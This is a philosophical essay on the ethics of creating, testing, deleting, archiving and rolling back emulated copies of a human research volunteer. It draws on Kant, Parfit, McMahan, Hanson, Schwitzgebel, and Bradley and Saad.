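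Ordinary parents also give their children a life that the children did not ask for and that is sure to include some pain. Shiffrin accepts this, and Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, describe her standard as strict liability, which makes parents answerable for the harm even if they were not careless. Parents have many years to make up for it, but Ana's team plans to delete the person it would owe amends.

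Hurley and Weinberg try to avoid disputes about what counts as harm. They argue that we wrong people by violating their claims on us, even if they end up better off. An airline that turns a passenger away because of his race wrongs him even if the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. Similarly, copy 40 could have a claim not to be tested against its will even if its life is good overall.

Parfit replies to such arguments that a person who is glad to exist would waive the claim. Similarly, we do not accuse a surgeon of assault for performing heart surgery on an unconscious patient who needs it, because we assume the patient would agree. Hurley and Weinberg answer that being glad afterwards shows only that one is better off existing, not that one gave permission. Parfit's reply is even weaker for copies, because the team can ask copy 40 instead of assuming its answer. The copy might say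 that it is glad to be running and does not want the team to delete it. Bostrom and Shulman propose designing and treating AIs so that they are likely to approve of having been created. The AIs would then be asked to approve of their treatment as well as their creation.

Parfit (2017) thought such choices could be wrong despite the non-identity problem. He called the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one "deeply mistaken", since that principle would allow us all to stop having children and so end human history. But he was more willing than Hurley and Weinberg to call an act wrong without saying that it wrongs anyone in particular. If the experiment is wrong only in that way, copy 40 has no complaint of its own, and Kant's rule against using persons does not explain why the experiment is wrong.

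### Whether creating someone can be using them

Even if the team can wrong a person by creating them, creating them may not count as *using* them. When an engineer presses the button to create copy 40, that copy does not exist yet, so it cannot be serving anyone's ends.

Hurley and Weinberg give the example of someone who pollutes your drinking water. If the water makes you ill, it does not matter whether you had been born when the pollution began. They would say that the polluter treated you as a "mere means", even though your illness was only a side effect. This stretches the phrase, because the polluter ignored you but had no use for you. The example shows that an act can wrong a person who does not exist yet, which is weaker than showing that it can use them.

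The team's relation to copy 40 is closer, because the plan cannot work without the copy. A recruiter who prints fraudulent contracts in January uses nobody until he finds his first victim in March, but then he uses her as he planned. Similarly, the team begins to use copy 40 by starting it, and the use lasts from the copy's first moment until the last test. Critics of the research therefore do not need to settle whether creating the copy counts as use, because the copy exists throughout the use that follows. Kavka needed to extend Kant's rule because the couple hand the child over at birth and have little to do with him afterwards.

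A rule against creating people for one's own purposes would also condemn many ordinary parents, who have children to be happy, to please their own parents or to have help on the farm. Cholbi (2017) considers whether having a child to make oneself happy treats the child merely as a means, and calls the question tricky for Kantian ethics. He writes that at first sight it does, but that the answer is complicated because Kant's formula is about how we treat "humanity". The formula also requires us to treat humanity always *at the same time* as an end. Most parents who wanted a baby to make themselves happy meet this requirement by looking after the child for its own sake.

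### The plan and the treatment

Suppose one team creates a copy for research, asks whether it will take part, and keeps it running when it says no. Another team creates a copy to keep a lonely person company. A year later, this second team runs short of research subjects, so it tests the copy against its will and deletes it. Only the second team uses a person merely as a means, so creating a copy for research is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it that way.

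The team's plan for a copy still affects whether starting it is wrong. Bradley and Saad list several things wrong with creating Emma, the emulation in their story. The company makes her for its own purposes, and it can foresee that it will harm her and that the harm will not be mainly for her benefit. They also think a company lacks an excuse that parents have. Raising children is an important part of a good life for many people, but a company has no life of its own to go well or badly. Ana's researchers do have lives of their own, but they are not starting copy 40 because they long to raise a child. Starting it is the first step in a wrong if they intend to ignore its objections, but may be innocent if they intend to ask whether it objects and accept the answer.

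Even if the non-identity defence is sound, it covers only the decision to start the copy. By the ninth day, copy 40 already exists, and the team must choose between deleting it, archiving it and letting it continue. The fact that it might never have existed is no longer relevant. If deletion is bad for the copy, which is a separate question, then the team can make it worse off than it would otherwise have been. The same is true of a painful test on the third day.

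The team could say that its funders would not pay for a whole life, so it would never have started the copy without being free to delete it. On this view, the copy could not have had its ten days without the deletion.

### Making up for harm with pleasure

The team might also give its copies a great deal of pleasure to make the package more attractive. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?*, compares this to paying someone to plant trees to offset a flight's carbon emissions. He objects that we do not normally let people offset harms in this way. Having helped a colleague get a large pay rise does not entitle you to punch her on the nose, even if the rise did her more good than the punch would do harm.

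People who create someone have even less right than others to treat that person as a mere means. Schwitzgebel imagines a couple who give their child eight very happy years and then have him painlessly killed so that they can afford a boat. The eight happy years do not excuse the killing. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2015) adds that if artificial beings owe their existence to us, we probably owe them more than we owe strangers.

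Schwitzgebel accepts that a benefit can sometimes justify a harm if the two are inseparable. A rescuer who cracks someone's ribs during CPR does nothing wrong, because there was no gentler way to save them. Some people defend killing humanely raised pigs by arguing that the farmer would not have bred them otherwise, but the farmer could still spare the pig when the time came. Schwitzgebel thinks the argument fails anyway for a being with a human-like mind. He imagines an owner telling an AI with such a mind that he will kill it to save $15 a month, and that this is fine because he made it on that condition and its life has been happy. Ana's team would be telling copy 40 much the same thing.

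The team could make the package harder to separate by installing a program that erases each copy after ten days and that nobody can stop. This would not help their case, because they would have chosen to make the copy impossible to save, whereas the rescuer does not choose that ribs must crack. Kavka's couple also cannot get out of their contract, but that does not excuse them for signing it.

Bradley and Saad discuss a similar defence, in which Emma's makers say that her life is good overall and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. They could also give her large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad have three replies. Companies would probably not provide the pleasure, just as most people buy cheaper meat instead of paying for animals to have good lives. If a company did provide it, letting Emma play a computer game for a few virtual years would hardly cancel the wrong of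 killing or brainwashing her. And benefits to one person cannot make up for wrongs to another, just as a thief does not make up for stealing from you by giving a stranger a generous gift.

The last reply matters most for Ana's copies. The fifty unedited copies might enjoy their ten days while some of the 150 variants live with confusion or despair. A team that reported high average happiness would be combining the experiences of different people, and copy 40's pleasant afternoons would not make a miserable variant's life any better.

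Even within one life, a small surplus of pleasure may not justify causing the bad moments. Kazez describes a parent who is both wildly fun and wildly nasty when she skips her medicine, so her children get perhaps one more minute of fun than of misery. Kazez doubts that this makes skipping the medicine permissible. A reader had objected earlier that a life worth living is one in which the good already outweighs the bad, so Kazez was counting the bad twice. That is a fair point about how good the life is, but neither it nor the second premise of the team's defence settles whether someone may cause the bad moments.

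Schwitzgebel allows that a large benefit may offset a small imposition. If you have just done your neighbours a huge favour, they may have no grounds to complain when your party runs until half past ten instead of ten. Similarly, if an AI's makers have given it a long run of happiness, perhaps they may insist that it perform a moderately unpleasant task. A team that had treated copy 40 well might therefore ask it to sit through a dull memory test and feel let down if it refused. But this reasoning does not come close to entitling the team to delete the copy.

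### Embryos, donor siblings and clones

Critics have previously accused scientists and parents of making human beings merely as means. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, lets countries permit research on embryos in the laboratory if the law protects the embryos adequately, but Article 18 prohibits creating human embryos for research. A country may therefore allow scientists to experiment on an embryo left over from fertility treatment, but not to make one for the same experiment. The prohibition depends entirely on what the embryo was created for.

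Scientists create both research embryos and copy 40 in order to study them, and they destroy both. But an embryo in a dish has no experiences or wishes, and people disagree about whether it is a person. A rule about the purpose for which embryos are created may be a reasonable compromise when people cannot agree on what anyone owes to the embryo itself. Applied to copies, the same rule would forbid the team to start copies for research but might let it experiment on copies left over from another project. That would be absurd if the copies are persons, since a leftover copy has as much right to refuse as any other.

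Donor siblings are closer to copies, because they are certainly persons. In the late 1980s, Abe and Mary Ayala of California could not find a bone marrow donor for their teenage daughter Anissa, who had leukaemia. They decided to have another baby, though the chance of a match was only about one in four. Marissa was born in 1990 and did match. When she was fourteen months old, doctors transplanted some of her marrow into her sister, who recovered. Critics accused the parents of having a baby merely as a means. The parents answered that they would love her whether or not she matched.

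Marissa, like copy 40, was created because somebody needed what her body could provide, and nobody could ask her first. But her marrow grew back, and she grew up in a family that wanted her for more than her marrow. The Ayalas' best defence is how they treated her afterwards. A couple who put the baby up for adoption right after the transplant would have far fewer defenders, and they would still have treated her better than the team treats its copies. The parents' answer also raises the question of whether the team would go on caring for a copy that turned out to be useless to the study.

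In *Nature* in March 1997, a few weeks after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the French geneticist Axel Kahn argued that creating human clones solely for spare cells would plainly violate Kant's principle. The British philosopher John Harris replied that the principle, as Kahn had stated it, would also rule out blood transfusions, because patients usually neither know nor care who gave the blood. Kahn answered that Kant forbids using people *exclusively* as means. Harris thought this left the principle too vague to be much use. He argued that the creator's motives hardly matter if existence is in the created person's interests and that person will be as autonomous as anyone else.

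The blood example is not very persuasive, because blood donors volunteer. Harris is more persuasive about motives, and the Ayala case supports him. But copy 40 does not meet his conditions. A clone would be a baby with the same genes as someone else, and could spend decades finding its own reasons to live, whatever its parents intended. Copy 40 has ten days, on the team's schedule. Harris's argument might excuse parents who clone a child for a selfish reason and then bring it up well, but not Ana's team.

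Most importantly, copy 40 begins as an adult with plans and attachments. Marissa Ayala learned what to want from life while living it, as a clone would, and Kavka's slave child has never been free. But copy 40 wakes with hopes that Ana formed when she expected to live for decades, and with a daughter whom it loves and will not see again. Ten days of music and conversation might be a good life for a being with no past, but a mother who has just learned that she is not going home could spend them grieving. The second premise may therefore be false even if the laboratory is comfortable. Researchers also lack the Ayalas' excuse that a baby can't be asked, because copy 40 is an adult.

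### Two defences that conflict

The first premise of the non-identity defence, that copy 40 would not otherwise have existed, is inconsistent with the claim that Ana agreed to the research for herself. Her agreement counts as the copy's own only if the copy is Ana. But if copy 40 is Ana, it existed for decades before the scan and would still have existed if the team had cancelled the experiment, so the premise is false. If copy 40 is instead a new person, the premise can be true, but that person did not agree to anything before the scan.

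A defender might try to keep both claims by appealing to Lewis's view that Ana and her copies were already different persons who shared a body before the scan. Copy 40 would then have been in the chair when Ana said yes, and would also owe its separate existence to the experiment. But if the team had lost its funding that afternoon, copy 40 would either have been the woman who went home or never have existed. In the first case, the experiment deprived it of the rest of her life. In the second, someone who remembers starting school and giving birth, and who on Lewis's view really did both, would never have lived because a grant fell through, which is very hard to believe. That view would also mean that copy 40 has a whole life behind it, and that the team gave it only the last ten days.

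The defender cannot use Parfit's view to rely on Ana's consent and also claim credit for creating a new person who would not otherwise exist. On his view, copy 40 is not strictly Ana but is related to her in much the way that she is related to her later selves. The defender could say that this relation is close enough for Ana's consent to carry over. But if the relation matters more than strict identity when we ask who consented, it should also matter more when we ask who has benefited.

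A defender would be more consistent to offer the two defences as alternatives. Either copy 40 is a new person and the experiment gave it a life worth having, or it is Ana and she volunteered. The defender then does not need to know which is true, but each defence has to work without the other.

If copy 40 is a new person, it has not consented, and the team's only justification is having created it. That might justify starting the run, but not giving the copy a test it refuses on the third day. If copy 40 is Ana, she did agree, but she may change her mind, as any volunteer in an ordinary trial may. The team also cannot tell her to be grateful for the ten days, because she would have had them anyway, at home with her daughter.

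## Whether a short life or a surviving original makes deletion acceptable

Even if copy 40's ten days were worth having, the team erased the copy when they could have kept it running. Defenders of the research can reply that a copy with such a short life has little to lose, that deletion is like forgetting an evening because Ana is still alive, and that any copy is replaceable because the team still has the scan. People often conflate these claims, but they rest on different ideas of what a copy is, and someone who accepts one may have to reject another.

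### What a copy loses

Copy 8 has the shortest run in the experiment, six hours, while copy 17 runs for three weeks. If early deletion harms a copy little, it should harm copy 8 least.

The standard account of why death is bad implies that deleting a copy sooner is worse for it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. Suppose that either copy could have run for thirty years. Copy 8 runs for only six hours and copy 17 for three weeks, so copy 8 loses slightly more. Bradley and Saad add that on accounts like Nagel's, death could be much worse for a digital mind than for a human, because the digital mind might have lived indefinitely or enjoyed more than we can.

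Nagel's account has a well-known difficulty with infants. A newborn has more years ahead of it than a twenty-year-old woman, but most people think it is worse for the woman to die. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan addresses this by counting people's ties to their own future as well as how much they lose. These ties include memory, character, and intentions that the later self would carry out. The weaker these ties would have been, the more he discounts the loss. A newborn has no plans and would remember nothing of its first weeks, so it has only a weak stake in the adult life it would have had.

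Copy 8 is only a few hours old, but unlike a newborn, it has had Ana's memories and her plans for the next thirty years since its first minute. If it kept running, it would remember this morning and act on what it decided then. On McMahan's view, deletion should therefore be about as bad for copy 8 as dying on the afternoon of the scan would have been for Ana. His discount could matter for some variants. If an edit stopped a variant from remembering one day on the next, the variant would have weaker ties to its future and less to lose, but only because the team had weakened those ties.

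Deletion could still deprive copy 40 of thirty years, even though the schedule gave it ten days and it had all ten. In an example of McMahan's, a soldier's bullet kills a young cavalry officer during a charge, but if it had missed, another soldier's bullet would have killed him a few seconds later. It would be absurd to conclude that the officer lost only a few seconds by being shot. If the team uses the schedule as an excuse, its excuse is worse than the first soldier's, because the team both set the schedule and carries out the deletion. Copy 40 is also unlike a patient with a fatal disease, whose future is short whatever her doctors do.

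Computing power is a limit, since one copy running at human speed might need about 20,000 high-end chips. But *The Age of Em* assumes that the cost of running an emulation falls roughly in proportion to its speed, and describes very slow running as a cheap form of retirement. If that held for Ana's copies, each would need about 20 chips at a thousandth of human speed, and all 200 would need 4,000, a fifth of what a single copy needs at full speed. At that speed, each copy would live for less than nine hours in a calendar year, so a child born on the day of the scan would be eighteen before the copy had lived a week. Still, a copy could reasonably prefer this to deletion, and the option weakens the claim that the team had no affordable alternative.

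Some copies may have no good future to lose. Bradley and Saad suggest that the best defence for destroying copies of Emma, the emulation in their story, may be that the company treats them so badly in other ways that continuing to exist would be worse for them than being destroyed. A variant in constant despair might want the team to delete it. But a laboratory that uses this defence has to admit that it caused the despair, and Ana's team could often reverse the edit instead.

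In one sense, copy 8 does lose less than copy 17. Only six hours of its experience exist nowhere else, compared with three weeks for copy 17. This matters if we regard the copies as parts of Ana's life, because she then loses only those hours or weeks.

### Forgetting an evening

Robin Hanson has made the best-known argument for regarding copies this way. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he imagines that you take a drug at the start of a party that will keep you from remembering the party. Towards the end of the evening, you could think that you are about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember anything you are doing. Or you could think that you will go on tomorrow and just won't remember tonight. A copy that will end after one short task can likewise regard itself as a new creature with a short life, or as part of a larger creature who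 will not remember this part.

The party example is plausible. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit reports taking sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last half-hour before he fell asleep. If he solved a practical problem during that time, he would forget the solution, so he had to leave himself a letter. He wrote as though to somebody else, but he did not conclude that he was about to die.

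During that half-hour, Parfit was related to the man who woke up much as copy 8 is related to Ana. Each pair shares a past, and the one who is about to stop passes nothing on to the other. People who think survival consists in memory and character therefore have to explain why copy 8's deletion is a death if the end of Parfit's half-hour was not. The difference is easier to explain for those who think survival requires the same brain, since Parfit's brain was still there in the morning and copy 8 has no part of Ana's.

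The two cases also differ in a way that does not depend on a theory of identity. Parfit could look forward to breakfast because the man who woke up after the half-hour would be the one eating it. Ana does not come after copy 8, because she leaves the laboratory while it is still running, and nobody wakes up when the team deletes it. Copy 8 could telephone her, which nobody can do with the person they will be tomorrow.

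Hanson predicts that short-lived copies will adopt the reassuring attitude "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along". In a longer talk on *The Age of Em*, he adds that a competitive world would select for that attitude. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) concludes that it hardly matters whether the attitude is correct, because at least some emulations will hold it and they will be the ones who volunteer for short tasks. We could therefore learn from a world full of contented short-lived copies which people had agreed to be copied, but not whether deletion was death.

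The attitude still has some moral importance. If Ana's team recruited people who sincerely regarded deletion as forgetting, deleting their copies would frustrate fewer of the copies' wishes. But someone who held this view could change their mind on learning that they were the copy.

In a story from Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, you have a deadline at work and order a one-day copy of yourself to help, only half listening while the company explains the procedure. The next morning you wake up in a pleasant hotel room and learn, on a video call with the original, that you are the copy. The original explains that after today's work and a good dinner you will go to sleep, and that tomorrow your life will continue without your memory of today. You say this might be dying. The original replies that we could describe any night's sleep as the end of one person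 and the start of another with the same body and memories.

This reply is clever, but after ordinary sleep someone wakes up remembering the day before, and after deletion no one wakes up with the copy's memories. The more useful part of Karnofsky's story is what happens when the copy still refuses. The other you offers to let it retire at slow speed if it does the work, and finally offers to let it stay at normal speed as something like an identical twin. If it chooses to stay at normal speed, the only penalty is that neither of you may make a temporary copy again. A laboratory confident that its copies would regard deletion as forgetting could make a similar offer, since it would expect few copies to accept.

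Another character in the same piece, Alice, has had her brain destroyed and emulated. She says she fears death because there would be nobody like her in the world, her story would stop in the middle, and the people who love her would lose her. When copy 17 is deleted, Ana's survival prevents most of this, so her daughter still has a mother. That probably explains much of why deleting a copy seems less terrible to us than an ordinary killing. But copy 17's own story still stops. If it became close friends with another copy in its second week, Ana could not continue the friendship, because she never met that copy.

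The two views of copies also imply opposite rankings of the two deletions. If deletion is forgetting, deleting copy 8 does almost no harm, while deleting copy 17 is more like a bout of amnesia, which most people would consider an injury. If each copy is a person with a separate future, deleting copy 8 is slightly worse. A cautious team therefore cannot make deletion safe by keeping its runs short, because short runs reduce the loss only if deletion is forgetting, which is the less serious case, and slightly increase it if deletion is killing.

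Even if the forgetting view is right, it would not excuse the tests. The guest at Hanson's party chooses to take the drug and spends the evening as she likes. Suppose instead that a doctor secretly gave a patient the same drug, did unpleasant tests on her for an evening and sent her home unharmed. She would have lost only an evening that she cannot remember, but he would still have used her merely as a means. If deleting copy 8 is like making Ana forget, the team's treatment of copy 8 before the deletion is like the doctor's treatment of his patient during the evening.

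Ana couldn't tell us how the evening went, either. Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers twenty years of working only two hours a day. Every day, a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, although he, or people exactly like him, spent over 99 percent of the time working. If the other 999 jobs had been miserable every day, he would remember the same pleasant life.

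### Merging the copies' memories into Ana

The forgetting would stop if the team could give Ana her copies' memories. Hanson assumes this will not be possible, because people will know how to copy, erase and speed up emulations but not how to combine their contents. Ana's team can also edit memories, but Ana still has an ordinary brain, so the team would have to write the memories into living tissue.

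If copy 8's memories could be merged into Ana's, Ana would remember a strange afternoon when she learned that she was a copy, and she could act on anything she had decided then. On theories that base survival on memory and character, copy 8 would come close to surviving its deletion, much as both halves of a divided mind survive when they reunite. On bodily theories, copy 8 would not survive, and Ana would have apparent memories of somebody else's last day.

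Merging all 200 copies would be much harder. Ana might be away from home for three weeks and return with five and a half years of laboratory memories, including 200 mornings of discovering that she would not be going home. Copy 17's three weeks would be about one percent of what she had acquired. Copy 17 probably would not survive in any interesting sense as so small a part of the mixture, and the woman who had to live with it probably would not be much like Ana. If the team had made one of the variants care more about the research than about its daughter, the team would also have to decide whether Ana should receive that preference along with the memories. Merging would work best for one or two copies with short runs, which have the fewest memories to save.

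The copies and Ana would also have to agree to merging, since copy 17 might not want Ana to know its private thoughts and Ana might not want to remember its fear. But the copies could welcome merging because Ana, who is outside the laboratory, would remember what the team did and could complain about it.

### An exact duplicate

The team can start another unedited copy from the scan at any time. If a hardware fault spoils copy 40's run on the sixth day, the team can delete that copy and start a replacement, losing only time. That does not necessarily make copy 40 itself replaceable.

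In the *Groundwork*, Kant distinguishes between price and dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. He says that skill and diligence at work have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have a "fancy price", because people enjoy them even when they don't need them. Something has dignity if it is above all price and so has no equivalent. For Kant, only morality, and humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

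Kant never had to consider an exact duplicate. Many people would say that a person is irreplaceable because nobody else has the same character, history and sense of humour. This can't explain why each of the fifty unedited copies would be irreplaceable, since they all start with the same traits and history. They also start with exactly the same capacity for morality, so if dignity depends on that capacity, Kant's own theory may seem to make each copy an equivalent of the others.

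When Kant says that persons have no equivalent, he is talking about how we may treat them, not about whether they are unique. A child's drawing may be unique and still have a price, even if only its parents would pay it. An equivalent, in Kant's sense, is something that makes an exchange acceptable. If I break your lamp, I can replace it with one just like it, because the loss was yours and you have a lamp again. If the team deletes copy 40 and starts copy 201, the loss was copy 40's, and copy 40 has received nothing. An exact duplicate may be everything the team wanted from copy 40, but that makes it an equivalent *for the team*, which is how we think about things with a price.

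The distinction lets the team treat copy 40's test scores as replaceable, since results have a price like any other product of work, but the team cannot infer from this that the person who produced the scores is replaceable too.

Non-Kantians can accept this too. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Practical Ethics* that it might be acceptable to replace one animal with another that is equally happy, if the animals have no sense of their own future. He did not extend this argument to beings who see themselves as having a future and want to live it, and Copy 40 is clearly such a being.

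A different kind of replacement looks much more acceptable. Suppose the team saves copy 40's state on the tenth day, starts that state on another computer and erases it from the first. Bostrom and Shulman hold that such "teleportation" can satisfy a person's interest in surviving, and that it need not be objectionable if the person consents. Karnofsky goes further in *What counts as death*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks his past and future selves are, in a deep sense, other people, and that new selves constantly replace him. He would not mind if someone vaporised him and made a copy of him elsewhere.

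In these cases the replacement continues from where the earlier run stops, so it remembers the tenth day and can carry out the plans made that day. If this is acceptable, it is probably because the person's life continues, and the exact likeness matters because it makes that possible. Copy 201 starts exactly as copy 40 was on its first morning, so it continues nothing that copy 40 has done since. Ana is no better as a replacement, because her life separated from copy 40's at the scan.

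Ana's team could give two unedited copies identical surroundings and identical random noise, so that they had the same thoughts at the same moments, and then delete one. All its plans would continue in the other. Some people think the two runs amount to a single experience, in which case the deletion takes nothing from anybody. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, so the deletion would halve the amount. Even if they are right, this must be the least bad deletion possible. But the second copy would be of little use to the team, because a run that must match the first in every detail produces no new data.

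### A life spent inside the experiment

Whether research uses a copy merely as a means is a separate question from how badly it harms the copy. Someone who forces a stranger at gunpoint to hold a ladder for a minute uses him merely as a means but does him little lasting harm. If a patient dies in a risky operation he freely chose, he suffers a far greater harm, but the surgeon has not used him merely as a means. None of the main accounts of mere use sets a minimum length of time. McMahan draws a similar distinction about killing. He thinks that how much people lose by dying depends on their age and prospects, but that the wrongness of killing them does not, so murdering a woman of eighty is as wrong as murdering a woman of twenty.

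A short run can reduce the harm, since a copy in distress suffers for less time. It can also make the manner of use worse, because the copy may do nothing between waking and deletion except serve the experiment. Suppose copy 8 spends its first hour learning that it is a copy and what will happen to it, and the next five hours doing tests. An ordinary volunteer might also give the team six hours and do the same tests. Afterward she goes back to her own concerns, while the team deletes copy 8, which has as many concerns as she does.

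Kant thought that treating people as ends requires us to help them, as far as we can, with the ends they have set themselves, as well as leaving them alone. Copy 8's ends include bringing up a daughter and making peace with a brother. Nobody could do much to help it with either in six hours, so the team's own schedule makes it almost impossible to treat copy 8 as an end, even if the team wants to.

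Unlike copy 8, the volunteer has time of her own after the tests. If copy 8 had agreed to the same six hours and then carried on with its life, there would be much less to complain about. Making the experiments longer would not solve the problem. Testing a copy against its will for three weeks is worse for it than doing so for six hours, and copy 17's mornings are still involuntary even though its evenings are free.

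A short life is not in itself an indignity. If a species of persons naturally lived for ten days, the shortness of their lives would not mean that anyone was using them, and they might fill those days with projects of their own. It would be different if someone set their lifespan according to how many days of data he needed.

Defenders might also point out that copy 8 remembers decades in which nobody was experimenting on it. If copy 8 is Ana, it lived those decades, and the team used only the last six hours of its life. But then its life was about as long as Ana's, and the team ended it in the middle. If copy 8 is somebody new, its life was short, and the team used all of it. The claim that a copy exists only briefly therefore fits badly with the claim that it is a forgotten part of Ana.

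The runs also add up to 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. That total measures how much of people's lives the team has used, not what any one person suffers, because no single copy lives through all of it. But if the copies are all parts of Ana, she would have lived through and forgotten five and a half years in the laboratory, rather than one evening.

Suppose the team responded to these worries by limiting every run to six hours. A laboratory with a fixed amount of testing to do can shorten its runs only by starting more of them, so the team would need 8,000 copies to obtain the same 2,000 days of running time. This might seem kinder to each copy, which would spend less time in the laboratory, but the team would use and delete forty times as many people. If each could otherwise have had thirty more years, the time they lost would rise from about 6,000 years to about 240,000. A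 single copy running for five and a half years would provide as many days of data, and only one copy would lose its future. But it could not replace a comparison between 200 copies, and holding it for so long would be a serious wrong if it objected.

### Archiving and rollback compared with deletion

If deletion is the problem, the team could archive its copies instead. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) thought that saved backups would allow something close to immortality for those who could afford them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AIs so that they can be compensated later, when it is safer to run them freely. Ana's team could similarly save its copies and promise them a longer run when computing power is cheaper.

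An archived copy has not permanently lost its future, but it may lose much of what it wanted from that future. If someone restarts copy 17 in thirty years, the little girl it remembers will be a woman of about its own age. If nobody ever restarts it, archiving deprives it of as much as deletion would. The value of archiving to the copy therefore depends on how likely someone is to restart it.

Bradley and Saad raise three doubts about using backups to avoid wrongfully destroying Emma. Backups would at best reduce wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation. It is unclear how often the company should make them, because personal identity is itself unclear. And someone might still wrongfully destroy the backups in the end.

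The first two doubts are less serious for Ana's copies than for Emma. Emma changes so much during her training that the company may destroy many different persons, and running a backup of each would create a whole population. Ana's team only has to save each copy once, when it stops. This adds no person to the world, because a saved state does not think, and restarting it later resumes the interrupted life. If the team always saves the last state, it also doesn't have to decide when to save a copy.

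The third doubt applies in full. A laboratory can run out of money, and its creditors may have no interest in preserving the 200 people in its storage. A promise to archive copy 17 is worth little unless someone has paid for the storage in advance and someone outside the team controls it. Archiving may become easier. *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations can afford to save themselves every five subjective minutes. In a world like that, a laboratory would have no excuse for failing to save each copy once.

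A team might have a stronger reason to delete a variant whose values had become dangerous. Bradley and Saad deny that destroying Emma is self-defence, since she poses no immediate threat and the company is responsible for any danger she poses. They compare it to assassinating innocent scientists because of what their abilities might lead to. The option of archiving weakens the self-defence argument further, because a variant that is not running cannot hurt anyone.

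Rollback is harder to classify because the team can roll a copy back by any amount. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive having memories erased, whereas wholesale deletion leaves nothing of them. If the team returns copy 17 to yesterday's state, copy 17 loses a day and seems to have survived with a gap in its memory. If the team returns it to the first minute of its run, everything since the scan is gone, and the result is the same as deleting copy 17 and starting a new copy. No particular day in between seems to mark where rollback stops being memory loss and becomes death.

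What happens after the rollback may matter most to the copy. If the team takes away one day and then lets the copy live for thirty years, it has taken very little of the copy's future. If the team rolls the copy back every night and repeats the same tests every morning, the copy may run for three weeks in total without ever reaching its second day. That copy spends as much time in the laboratory as copy 17 and has even less chance to pursue anything of its own, since copy 17 could finish a book. It might also be cheerful every morning, as Emma is when the company keeps returning her to the end of a nice vacation.

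All this favours archiving, but a copy could have good reasons to refuse it. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole even one copy of a person, they could secretly make millions more and use torture to force them to work. An archived copy cannot defend itself or know that anyone has stolen it. If copy 17 did not trust the people who would keep its state, it could sensibly ask the team to delete it. Before it decided, the team should tell it honestly how secure the archive was. But deletion would protect only copy 17, because a thief who took Ana's scan could start as many other copies as he liked.
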